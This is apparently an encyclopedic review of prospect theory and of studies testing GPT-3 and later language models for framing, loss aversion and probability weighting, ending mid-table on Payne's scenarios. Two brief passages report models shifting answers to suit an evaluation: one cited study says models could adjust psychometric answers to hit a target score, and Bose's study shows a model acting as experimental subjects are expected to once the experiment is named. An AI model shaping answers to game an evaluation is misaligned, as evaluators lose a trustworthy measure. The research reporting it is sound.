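# Framing, loss aversion and risky choice in large language models

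## Prospect theory and the first test on GPT-3

Prospect theory describes how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979 as a rival to expected utility theory, which economists used both to describe how people choose and to prescribe how they should. Since 2022, researchers have given large language models the same kinds of choices to see whether their answers depart from expected utility theory in the same ways people's do.

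In prospect theory, a prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, such as an 80% chance of 4,000 and a 20% chance of nothing. Its expected value is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, which here is 3,200. Anyone who cared only about expected value would choose this prospect over a sure 3,000. But when Kahneman and Tversky, in *Prospect Theory* (1979), asked 95 people to choose between the two, 80% took the sure 3,000. The amounts were hypothetical and in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family's net income was about 3,000 a month.

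### The formulas

Prospect theory departs from expected utility theory in two places. It assumes that people value gains and losses, counted from a reference point (usually what they have now), and not their final wealth. It also assumes that people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which need not equal the stated probability. The 1979 paper described the shape of both functions. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, wrote down equations and fitted them to the choices of 25 graduate students. The value function is:

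v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

The 1992 paper allows a separate exponent for losses, but the median estimate was 0.88 for both gains and losses, so one symbol is enough for both. An exponent below 1 means that each additional dollar adds less value than the one before. At 0.88, doubling a gain multiplies its value by 1.84 instead of 2. The coefficient λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. Its median estimate was 2.25, and a value of 1 would mean no loss aversion.

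The weighting function is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. Values below 1 give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.61, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.13 and a 95% chance gets about 0.79.

Together the two functions imply a fourfold pattern, and the students' choices followed it. When the probability was at least 50%, 10% of choices were risk-seeking for gains, compared with 87% for losses. When the probability was 10% or less, the pattern reversed, with 78% risk-seeking choices for gains and 20% for losses. This fits with people buying lottery tickets even though they are cautious about likely gains, and buying insurance even though they gamble to avoid likely losses.

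Suppose someone with these median parameters considers a coin flip that could lose $100. How large must the possible gain G be before the flip is worth taking? The two sides balance when:

w(0.5) · G^0.88 = w(0.5) · 2.25 · 100^0.88

The weight is 0.421 on the left, where γ is 0.61, and 0.454 on the right, where it is 0.69. The right-hand side comes to about 58.8, so G^0.88 is about 140 and G is about $274. Nearly all of the premium comes from λ, because with λ at 1 and the other parameters unchanged, $109 would be enough. The students' median answer to this question was $202, which is less than the formula gives. Each parameter is a median over 25 separate fits, so together they need not reproduce the median answer to any one question.

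The figure of 2.25 became the customary benchmark, though later estimates are lower. Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer found an average λ of 1.96 in a meta-analysis of published estimates. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart refitted the raw data from a smaller set of experiments and found 1.31. Researchers also disagree about whether people are loss averse for small stakes. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that people generally dislike even bets more as the stake grows. Ert and Erev argued in 2013 that much of the apparent loss aversion for small sums comes from the way experimenters pose the question. In the 1992 data, loss aversion was, if anything, stronger for the smaller stake, as the students wanted a possible gain of 2.44 times the possible loss when the loss was $25 and 1.87 times when it was $150. A language model with a λ of 1.3 would therefore fall well below the customary benchmark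 but match one of the two meta-analyses.

### Risk aversion, reflection, framing and loss aversion

Ordinary risk aversion is a preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same or a higher expected value. The 80% who took the sure 3,000 were risk averse in this sense, and neither option involved a loss.

The reflection effect is the tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains but seek it when choosing between losses of the same size. Kahneman and Tversky asked respondents to choose between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, and 92% took the gamble, although its expected loss was larger.

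A framing effect occurs when describing the same outcomes differently changes people's choices. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine that they had received 1,000 and could either gain another 500 for certain or take an even chance of gaining another 1,000. A second group imagined that they had received 2,000 and could either lose 500 for certain or take an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups therefore faced the same choice between ending with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 16% chose the gamble, compared with 69% in the second.

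Loss aversion is easy to confuse with the other three because they often appear together. It is the extra weight a person gives to a loss compared with an equal gain, so measuring it requires a choice that involves both, like the coin flip above. In a choice between losses only, λ multiplies the value of both options and cannot change which is better. The exponent and the decision weights alone could therefore produce the full reflection and framing effects in a person with λ = 1.

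### GPT-3 as an experimental subject

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is a language model with 175 billion parameters. Developers first train a base model only to predict text. They then usually give it further training, called post-training, to follow instructions, to give answers that people judge better, or to reason step by step. OpenAI used the name "Davinci" for both base and post-trained models. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) distinguishes the original "DaVinci" from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned on instructions, and text-davinci-003, which it had tuned on both instructions and human feedback.

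In February 2022, *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* gave GPT-3 its first framing problem, a well-known choice between two treatments for a deadly disease. One version describes the outcomes by how many people are saved, and the other by how many die. GPT-3 chose the risky treatment 45% of the time in the "saved" version and 74% in the "die" version. In Tversky and Kahneman's original 1981 study, people chose it 28% and 78% of the time.

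That summer, Binz and Schulz (2022) ran a much broader test in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. They treated the model as a participant in psychology experiments on decisions, information search, deliberation and causal reasoning. A revised version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) and drew wide attention. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, credited it with spreading the use of psychological methods to test language models. Binz and Schulz call their main model only "Davinci", so it is unclear whether they tested a base model or a post-trained one.

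The first test on GPT-3 began with 12 vignettes, short hypothetical scenarios from the psychological literature. One of them, the Linda problem, describes an outspoken woman with a history of activism and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second option cannot be more likely than the first, but most people choose it, and so did GPT-3. GPT-3 also gave the intuitive but wrong answer to all three items of the Cognitive Reflection Test, including the one about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together.

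GPT-3 answered six of the 12 problems correctly, and Binz and Schulz classed all 12 answers as human-like. The second score is generous because they counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a common human mistake. In Wason's card task, for example, the subject must say which of four cards (A, K, 4 and 7) to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. Most people name A and 4, but GPT-3's correct answer, A and 7, still counted as human-like.

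Small rewordings undid much of this. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A, K, GPT-3 answered A and K. One vignette describes a hit-and-run in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. GPT-3 answered 20% when they asked how likely it was that the cab was black. When they wrote, nonsensically, that the bat cost a dollar more than the bat, GPT-3 still answered that the ball cost ten cents. It had answered questions about poisonous pills correctly, but gave contradictory answers when they posed the same problem with objects that set off a machine.

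Binz and Schulz therefore moved on to tasks with many computer-generated trials. For risky choice, they took more than 13,000 pairs of gambles from a benchmark of human decisions and measured regret, which is the expected value of the better option minus that of the chosen option. Of the four GPT-3 models (Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci), only Davinci, the largest, did better than chance, and none reached the human level. For the 2023 version of the paper, they repeated the task on 2,500 of the gambles with twelve variants of the prompt, changing the instruction, the currency and the option labels. Performance was better than chance but below the human level with ten of the variants, and did not differ significantly from chance with the other two.

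### The test for biases

Regret measures how good choices are, but a chooser can make poor ones for many reasons unrelated to prospect theory. To test for the biases that prospect theory describes in people, Binz and Schulz used Kahneman and Tversky's original problems, which come in pairs. The problems in each pair differ in one feature that should not affect the choice, or should not affect it in the way it does in people.

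Each prompt offered an Option F and an Option J and broke off just before the letter of the answer. Binz and Schulz took the probability that GPT-3 would continue with F, balancing the order of the options, and compared the two problems of a pair by the difference in log-odds:

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

They arranged each pair so that a positive result is the human direction, and zero means that the change of problem had no effect.

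The preprint's framing pair, Problems 12 and 13, restates the choice with the 1,000 and 2,000 bonuses in dollars. GPT-3 chose the gamble with probability 0.5151 in the gain version and 0.6165 in the loss version. Its log-odds of gambling were therefore about 0.41 higher in the loss version (0.475 − 0.060). Among respondents in the 1979 study, 16% chose the gamble in the gain version and 69% in the loss version, a log-odds difference of 2.46. The loss wording thus multiplied the odds of gambling by 1.5 for GPT-3 and by almost 12 for people.

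The same arithmetic works for the other pairs. The percentages and probabilities below are for the option with the larger possible gain or loss.

| Pair | People (1979) | Log-odds difference | GPT-3 | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: gain version → loss version | 16% → 69% | 2.46 | 0.515 → 0.617 | 0.41 |
| Certainty: 2,400 for sure or a gamble on 2,500 → both options without their shared 66% chance of 2,400 | 18% → 83% | 3.10 | 0.205 → 0.386 | 0.89 |
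| Certainty: 80% chance of 4,000 or a sure 3,000 → 20% or 25% chance of the same sums | 20% → 65% | 2.01 | 0.280 → 0.223 | −0.30 |
| Overweighting: 45% chance of 6,000 or 90% of 3,000 → 0.1% or 0.2% chance | 14% → 73% | 2.81 | 0.060 → 0.493 | 2.73 |
| Reflection: 80% chance of 4,000 or a sure 3,000, as gains → as losses | 20% → 92% | 3.83 | 0.280 → 0.690 | 1.75 |
| Isolation: two-stage game → the same odds in one stage | 22% → 65% | 1.88 | 0.668 → 0.223 | −1.94 |
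| Insurance and lottery: 0.1% chance of 5,000 or a sure 5, as losses → as gains | 17% → 72% | 2.53 | 0.826 → 0.095 | −3.81 |

Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 showed three of Kahneman and Tversky's six biases: the framing effect, the certainty effect (an extra preference for an outcome because it is guaranteed) and the overweighting of small probabilities. They found no reflection effect, isolation effect (ignoring a stage that both options share) or sensitivity to magnitude (giving the same difference more weight between small sums than between large ones). These conclusions and the regret statistics also appear in the 2023 article; the choice probabilities here come from the preprint.

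In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave the original 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Twelve of the 13 contrasts replicated, though the effects were somewhat weaker than in the original study. Binz and Schulz took their human benchmark from this replication.

The evidence for GPT-3's three biases is weaker. Any positive difference counted as a human-like bias, whether it was 0.41 or 2.73. In the framing pair, GPT-3 was more likely to choose the gamble in both versions, whereas most people switched. The two certainty pairs in the table show effects in opposite directions. The high overweighting score may partly reflect a loss of preference. When the chances of winning were only 0.1% and 0.2%, GPT-3 chose each prize almost exactly half the time, while 73% of people chose the larger one.

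The insurance and lottery pair strengthens the last doubt. Each problem offers a choice between a 0.1% chance of 5,000 and a certain 5, which have the same expected value. People prefer the gamble when the amounts are gains and the certain 5 when they are losses. Kahneman and Tversky took these preferences as evidence that people overweight very low probabilities. GPT-3 did the reverse on both, taking the gamble with probability 0.095 for gains and 0.826 for losses.

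The finding that GPT-3 showed no reflection effect also needs qualifying. GPT-3 moved in the human direction on three of the four pairs Kahneman and Tversky used to introduce the effect, and it reversed its preference on the pair in the table. (The 2023 article also defines the effect backwards, as risk-seeking for gains and risk aversion for losses, but the preprint lists the pairs correctly.) "Three of six" is a fair count of the published verdicts, but it oversimplifies how GPT-3 handled risk, because the answers varied a good deal within a single bias. An informal follow-up, *Risk aversion and GPT-3*, found that the model preferred a sure sum to an even chance of a prize even when the sure sum was 80% below the gamble's expected value. GPT-3 had been almost indifferent in the gain version of the framing pair, where the sure sum equalled the gamble's expected value.

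None of the 17 problems, as Kahneman and Tversky designed them, mixes a gain with a loss in one choice. Binz and Schulz therefore did not measure λ, and their framing result is not evidence that GPT-3 was loss averse. The preprint's wording of Problem 15 accidentally creates one exception. An option that should carry a 25% chance of losing 4,000 and a 25% chance of losing 2,000 gives the second amount only as "2,000 dollars", which a reader could take as a gain. If GPT-3 received that wording, the option looked much better than it should have. That would weaken the negative result on magnitude, which depends on this problem, but it still would not provide usable evidence about λ. Later researchers have estimated λ in newer models with gambles that do mix gains and losses.

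Binz and Schulz warned that GPT-3's training data probably included the vignettes or close variants of them. In *A psychological look at GPT-3*, a trade-press article, Binz said of the Linda problem that the model might have learned both the task and the answer people usually give. They thought the computer-generated tasks avoided this problem. That is reasonable for the 13,000 assorted gambles but much less so for the bias test, which keeps the sums and percentages that Kahneman and Tversky printed in 1979 and that textbooks have repeated ever since. The twelve prompt variants do not address this concern, because Binz and Schulz used them to check regret on the gambles, not the biases. It remained unclear whether GPT-3 was repeating familiar answers or had learned something more general, and later researchers investigated this by changing the numbers and the stories.

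## Framing, loss aversion and probability weighting in later models

By 2026, researchers were comparing reasoning models, which developers train to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, with conversational models, which are chat models without that training. Earlier studies had fitted prospect theory to a few models at a time, with mixed results. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, reported broadly human-like risk aversion, loss aversion and overweighting of small probabilities in three commercial models. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, found behavior that was neither fully human-like nor fully rational.

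### Framing

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same three choices:

- an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500
- a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96
- a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4

Each choice had a gain version and a loss version. Ge and colleagues also presented the options in both orders, with and without a request to explain the answer, and sometimes as lists of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities. That made 324 questions per model, and they asked each one ten times.

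The seven leading models in the study fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with a rule of always choosing the option with the higher expected value. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. None of the seven closely matched human choices, and the highest correlation with them was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the expected-value rule, probably because the problems were of a kind known to lead people away from it.

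Swapping the order of the options made little difference to the reasoning models but swayed the conversational ones strongly, and more than it swayed people. Ge and colleagues report the same pattern for what they call framing. However, they changed gains into losses of the same size, which tests the reflection effect. Their measure of consistency is:

1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p is the share of answers that choose a given prospect. Someone who follows expected value takes the 80% chance of gaining 5,000 and, in the loss version, the sure loss of 3,500, which gives a score of 1. Someone who shows a complete reflection effect makes the opposite choice in both versions and also scores 1. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, of whom 20% gambled for gains and 92% for losses, would score 0.88. A group that split evenly on both versions would also score 1.

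The high human score therefore does not show that people resist framing. The reasoning models clearly lacked the human reflection effect, because they followed expected value. The conversational models scored low because they often chose the same prospect whether it was a gain or a loss. A tendency to pick the first option would also produce this pattern, so the order effect may explain part of the result.

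In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) found no benefit from reasoning. Kraishan tested seven models on six biases, with five short workplace stories for each, and compared reasoning models with a close relative or with the same model with reasoning turned off. The framing score was −0.336 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a negative score is supposed to mean a shift against the human direction. Across all six biases, the reasoning models' scores were 0.031 further from zero than those of their counterparts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's bias, but the range of reasoning lengths was limited because GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer whatever limit Kraishan set.

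The stories explain much of the conflict. They come from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), whose framing items contain no gamble. The model plays a manager, reads a percentage and rates something on a seven-point scale. One version might report that 90% of deliveries arrived on time, and the other that 10% arrived late. In the lotteries of Ge and colleagues, a reasoning model can calculate two expected values and pick the larger. In the stories, no calculation produces the right rating, and the model sees only one version at a time. Reasoning could well help with the lotteries but not with the ratings.

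The negative sign is harder to interpret. Malberg and colleagues score most items as:

k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

For framing, a₁ is the rating after the positive wording and a₂ is the rating after the negative wording. The constant k is 1 or −1 and sets the direction of the bias. Kraishan subtracts in the opposite order, so if the study reused the benchmark's k without changing its sign, −0.336 would be the ordinary human effect, with ratings about two points lower after the negative wording.

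Malberg and colleagues found an average framing score of +0.41 in 20 older models, and positive scores for most other biases. In the newer study, every bias except anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate) had a negative average score. A sign error would explain that pattern, but Kraishan says that positive scores indicate bias in the same direction as humans, and suggests that preference training may have pushed newer models past neutrality. The paper does not list k for each item, so the direction remains uncertain, although the size of the shift does not depend on the direction.

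Kahneman and Tversky used bonuses of 1,000 and 2,000 to describe the same risky choice in two ways, which neither experiment does. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 240 scenarios in which someone considers a treatment, an investment, a course or a legal claim. One version gives, for example, a 60% chance of a favorable outcome, and another gives a 40% chance of not achieving it. Seven models had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

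The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of matched cases, but switched it between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Loss wording therefore mostly made the advice more cautious. It made people gamble more in Kahneman and Tversky's problem, but the alternative there was a sure loss, whereas here the loss wording drew attention to how the action could fail.

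Random variation explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, Zhang and colleagues found that repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to different wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time. Reasoning models did not stand out either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which followed expected value closely in the lotteries, changed its recommendation in 32.6% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 33.4%. The rate was 29.2% for GPT-4.1 mini, an older conversational model, and 63.3% for GPT-4o mini.

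Stating both probabilities in the prompt was the most effective remedy, cutting the rate of change from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves cut it only to 22.8%.

Some evidence points the other way. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances. According to Kraishan, two reasoning models in that study, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were less affected by framing than the others but showed no comparable advantage on the other biases.

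### Loss aversion

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, estimated λ from choices between a sure sum and a 50/50 gamble, with stakes of £0.20 to £12. Some gambles combined a gain with a loss. Across nine post-trained models, the estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. All are well below the customary human benchmark of 2.25, but the range includes the lower meta-analytic estimate of 1.31.

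Most of the models largely followed expected value. Five of the nine took at least 94% of the gambles with the higher expected value and at most 10% of those with the lower. When the expected values were equal, most models preferred the sure sum, gambling on 11% to 38% of trials. That is ordinary risk aversion and does not require λ above 1. Two models chose so erratically that their parameters mean little. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles that had the lower expected value, and no formula fitted Llama 4 Maverick's choices well.

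Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how winning or losing each sum would feel, from −50 to +50. When each outcome had its own prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Llama 3.1 70B did so only for sums above about £2. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but equal losses only about halfway to the bottom. People rate gains and losses about equally in this task.

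The ratings also differed little between small and large sums. The fitted exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37, far below the human figure of 0.88, so even small sums often received ratings near the end of the scale.

Most of this disappeared when two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rated many outcomes together in a single prompt and could compare them. Their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so their ratings grew almost in proportion to the money. The preference for gains vanished in GPT-5 nano and became a slight tilt towards losses in Kimi K2.5. In a second experiment, which used stock prices instead of gambles, rating outcomes together removed the asymmetry in both models.

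Formulas that used a model's own ratings did not reliably predict its choices better than formulas based on money. The choices resembled the joint ratings more than the isolated ones, possibly because a choice always presents at least two outcomes side by side.

Post-training is probably not the only source of the stronger ratings for gains. Marks and Vollberg found them in older data from Llama 3.1 405B, a base model. The average scale of its ratings was 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses, and the scale was larger for gains in 62% of 60 simulated participants. They call this result preliminary because it comes from a single base model. It also concerns ratings rather than choices.

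Kraishan reports a loss aversion score of −0.586, which would mean that models preferred the risky option. The same uncertainty about the sign applies, and the five items disagreed so much that the 95% interval runs from −0.914 to +0.031. The items themselves are also flawed. Each offers a sure gain of some amount a, or an even chance of either gaining m times that amount or losing a. The expected value of the gamble is:

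½ma − ½a = (m − 1)a / 2

The gamble's expected value exceeds a only when m is above 3, but Malberg and colleagues allow any m above 2. With a at 100 and m at 2.5, the gamble is worth 75 on average. A model that takes the sure 100 is choosing the option with the higher expected value, yet the benchmark counts its answer as loss aversion. Even when m is above 3, a preference for the sure sum could be plain risk aversion. These items are therefore weak evidence against the estimates near 1 from the mixed gambles.

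### Probability weighting and the limits of fitted parameters

Ge and colleagues fitted γ separately for prospects with stated probabilities and for prospects presented only as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They also tried to estimate λ. The estimates of γ and λ in the table come from two different versions of their equations.

| Chooser | γ, stated probabilities | γ, past payoffs | λ, stated probabilities | λ, past payoffs |
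|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.58 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 3.42 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.92 | 66 | 0.89 |

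Three pairs of prospects are too few to establish that people and nearly all the models overweight small probabilities to the same mild degree, as the first column suggests. The γ estimate of 0.81 for GPT-5.1 lies outside its own 95% interval of 1.14 to 1.22. That estimate was paired with a value-function exponent of 0.87, while the other version of the equations gave an exponent of 1.33 and a γ of 1.16. Both combinations favor the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs, as would a chooser with no distortion at all.

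The test can still detect strong distortion. With Tversky and Kahneman's median values for gains (an exponent of 0.88 and a γ of 0.61), the formulas predict a preference for the sure 3,500 and the 10% chance of 7, though each has a lower expected value than its alternative. The reasoning models' choices rule out that combination of parameters, but they are consistent with a γ of 0.8, 1 or 1.2.

The lists of past payoffs are more informative because the frequencies vary slightly between lists, so each list poses a different problem. With these lists, γ was almost exactly 1 for the reasoning models and for Claude Haiku 4.5. The other three conversational models had values between 0.72 and 0.82, which implies some overweighting of small probabilities. But prospect theory described the conversational models poorly in this condition. The correlation between their fitted and actual choices was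 only 0.45 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.94 for the reasoning models. One likely reason is that the theory has no term for the order of the options.

The estimates of λ are worse, for a mathematical reason. Researchers usually assume that a chooser picks prospect A over prospect B with probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u is the total value of a prospect, and β measures how consistently the chooser takes the better one. At β = 0 the choice is random, and a very high β makes it nearly certain. Now suppose A is a chance p of losing x, and B is a chance q of losing y. Every value contains the factor λ, so:

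β(u(A) − u(B)) = βλ(w(q)y^α − w(p)x^α)

Only the product of β and λ affects the choice, so a λ of 2 with a β of 10 gives the same predictions as a λ of 1 with a β of 20. Adding problems that involve only gains can identify β, but λ then measures how much more consistent the choices are for losses than for gains, rather than loss aversion. When a chooser is almost perfectly consistent, β becomes very large and nearly any λ will fit.

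This explains the strange values in the table. The three reasoning models behaved much alike, yet two have a λ of 1,000, the highest value Ge and colleagues allowed, and the third has 0.57. The human estimate falls from 66 to 0.89 between the two conditions. Ge and colleagues therefore drop λ from their main analysis and fit one β for gains and another for losses, but they still treat the ratio of the two as a proxy for loss aversion, which is open to the same objection. A published λ is informative only if the experiment included gambles that combine gains and losses, as Marks and Vollberg's did.

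In *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that prospect theory did not reliably describe the models' choices when the researchers expressed uncertainty with words such as "maybe", matched to the probabilities those words usually convey. Parameters fitted to exact percentages may therefore not carry over to ordinary language.

The consistency parameter β is more useful for comparing stages of training. Ge and colleagues examined open models that come in both a conversational and a reasoning version. When probabilities were stated, the reasoning version was more consistent and closer to expected value in all three pairs. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, also has public checkpoints from three successive stages: imitation of example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The reasoning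 version of its 7-billion-parameter model already followed expected value after the first stage, and the later stages changed little. The conversational version started from that checkpoint but became less consistent after its own round of imitation training.

Ge and colleagues conclude that the imitation stage may be the main source of the difference, and that the two later stages had no systematic effect. Their figures for past payoffs fit this conclusion less well, because β for gains rose between the first and second stages. It rose from 22 to the maximum of 1,000 in the smaller reasoning model, from 418 to 1,000 in the larger one and from 1.4 to 2.9 in the conversational model.

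It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from lasting changes in the model and how much from the reasoning it writes before each answer. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. The prompts did not specify whether the explanation should come before the choice, so a model could have picked an option first and done the arithmetic afterwards.

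## Whether the biases are memorized, imitated or learned as a general pattern

A language model could give human-like answers to gambles for at least three reasons. It could recall a published problem and the answer most people gave. It could imitate people, based on descriptions of how they behave. Or it could have a general tendency, such as giving losses extra weight, that affects its choices even when nothing in the problem refers to people or psychology.

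If a model has memorized the answers, the effects should be strong on the original problems and weak or erratic once the story and numbers change. If it is imitating people, the effects can carry over to new problems, but a sentence about human behavior in the prompt should shift the answers. If it has learned a general pattern, the effects should appear without such a sentence and be similarly strong across topics. These explanations can overlap, because a model might learn a general pattern by learning to predict what people write.

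### The argument for memorization

The argument for memorization is that the training text contains both the classic problems and the usual human answers, and a model that recalls both will give the majority human answer.

The first premise is very likely true, although developers rarely publish their training data. Researchers have tested whether models memorized other psychological material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 models and four widely used questionnaires, and reports that models accurately recalled the items and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

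*LogProber* (2024) describes a method that does not require the model to recite anything. In a memorized passage, each next word soon becomes predictable, so the running total of the words' log-probabilities levels off early. The method fits this curve to the total, where x is the position in the text:

f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

A high B suggests memorization. The method was tested on the well-known items of the Cognitive Reflection Test and on rewritten versions published after the model's training. *Centaur* (2024) applied it to Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text, and found no evidence of memorized prompts. None of these tests included Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 gambles, so the premise that models have memorized them rests on how often other texts have reprinted them.

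The second premise is safer still, because Kahneman and Tversky printed the percentage of respondents who chose each option alongside the problems.

The third premise is the weak one. On the insurance and lottery pair, with its 0.1% chances, GPT-3 reversed the usual human preferences, so it was not repeating the published majority answer. It may instead have picked up the best-known summary of prospect theory, that people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. That rule fails here because people do the opposite when probabilities are very small. This is only a guess, and the rule does not fit all of GPT-3's other answers. GPT-3 could also have recalled the published answers to some of the other problems, even though it did not do so here.

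Memorization could also hide a bias, because texts that present a famous fallacy usually explain the correct answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and probabilities instead of text, on a conjunction problem like Linda's. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the original version and wrong in all 500 responses to an edited one. Memorization could explain this difference, but Jev's results differed just as much among 30 new versions that the researchers wrote, none of them famous. It was always right on eleven of these and always wrong on nine.

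### What new problems can rule out

*Machine Psychology* (2023) criticizes many studies for reusing published prompts unchanged, and recommends new or computer-generated ones. A model can't answer a new problem by word-for-word recall, but it could still recognize the type of problem and apply what it has learned about how people respond. This is a particular concern with near-copies of published problems, such as the lotteries of Ge and colleagues.

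Altered problems can also make a bias look memorized when it may not be. On the original framing problem, loss wording raised the probability Jev gave to the risky option by 34 percentage points on average. On an edited version, it lowered that probability by 11 points. Jev still chose the certain option almost every time in both versions. Familiarity with the original could explain the reversal, but because only one original and one edited problem were compared, so could any other difference between the two stories.

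*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used four topics, each in both gain and loss wording: a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire. When answering without written reasoning, all six models chose the safe option less often with loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. The outbreak made up a quarter of the choices for each wording, so it could have produced a gap of at most 25 points by itself, and the effect must extend beyond that textbook topic. The effect could still come from a familiar template, because all four scenarios put 600 units (or $600,000) at risk and include an option that saves a third for certain, as the original disease problem does.

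When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read further details about the options, most of their remaining gap came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths. In that scenario, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 73% of the time and GPT-4o 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. The scenario's familiarity and its explicit mention of deaths are both possible reasons, but Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither.

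*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) varied the familiarity of the problem and, separately, whether the prompt revealed that it was part of an experiment. OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120B received either the textbook disease problem or an invented one about logistics failures. The prompt either named the psychological effect under study or presented the problem as a routine task. The table shows how much more often the model chose the sure option with gain wording than with loss wording. The human benchmark for this difference is about 0.50.

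| Problem | Routine task | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Invented | 0.02 | 0.79 |

Recall of the textbook problem cannot explain this, because the famous wording had almost no effect without the label, and the effect with the label was larger on the invented problem. When the model was told which experiment it was in, it behaved as subjects in that experiment are supposed to behave, which fits imitation much better. Bose cautions that each column compares only one pair of problems. The study also did not test incorrect labels, which would show whether the model follows the name of the experiment or identifies the experiment from the task.

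The near-zero effect without a label seems to conflict with the large gaps that Chandramouli and Gernand found. Differences between the models tested may explain this, since earlier lottery experiments also found that wording changes that affected conversational models had little or no effect on reasoning models.

### Payne's scenarios

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the latter both with and without its reasoning mode. Binz and Schulz had already tested prospect theory with large language models in 2022, and other researchers had fitted the theory's parameters in 2024, so Payne is mistaken in calling these experiments the first.

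The scenarios were new, and each offered a choice between a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, all with an expected value of 0.5. Payne scored these options 0, 1 and 2 for riskiness, then subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version. A positive difference means the model took more risk in the loss version, as people tend to. The averages below are calculated from Payne's figures for each model.

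| Scenario | Setting | Range across models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | Civilian | 1.40 to 1.84 | 1.67 |
| Business merger | Civilian | −0.24 to 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Career change | Civilian | −0.60 to −0.37 | −0.51 |
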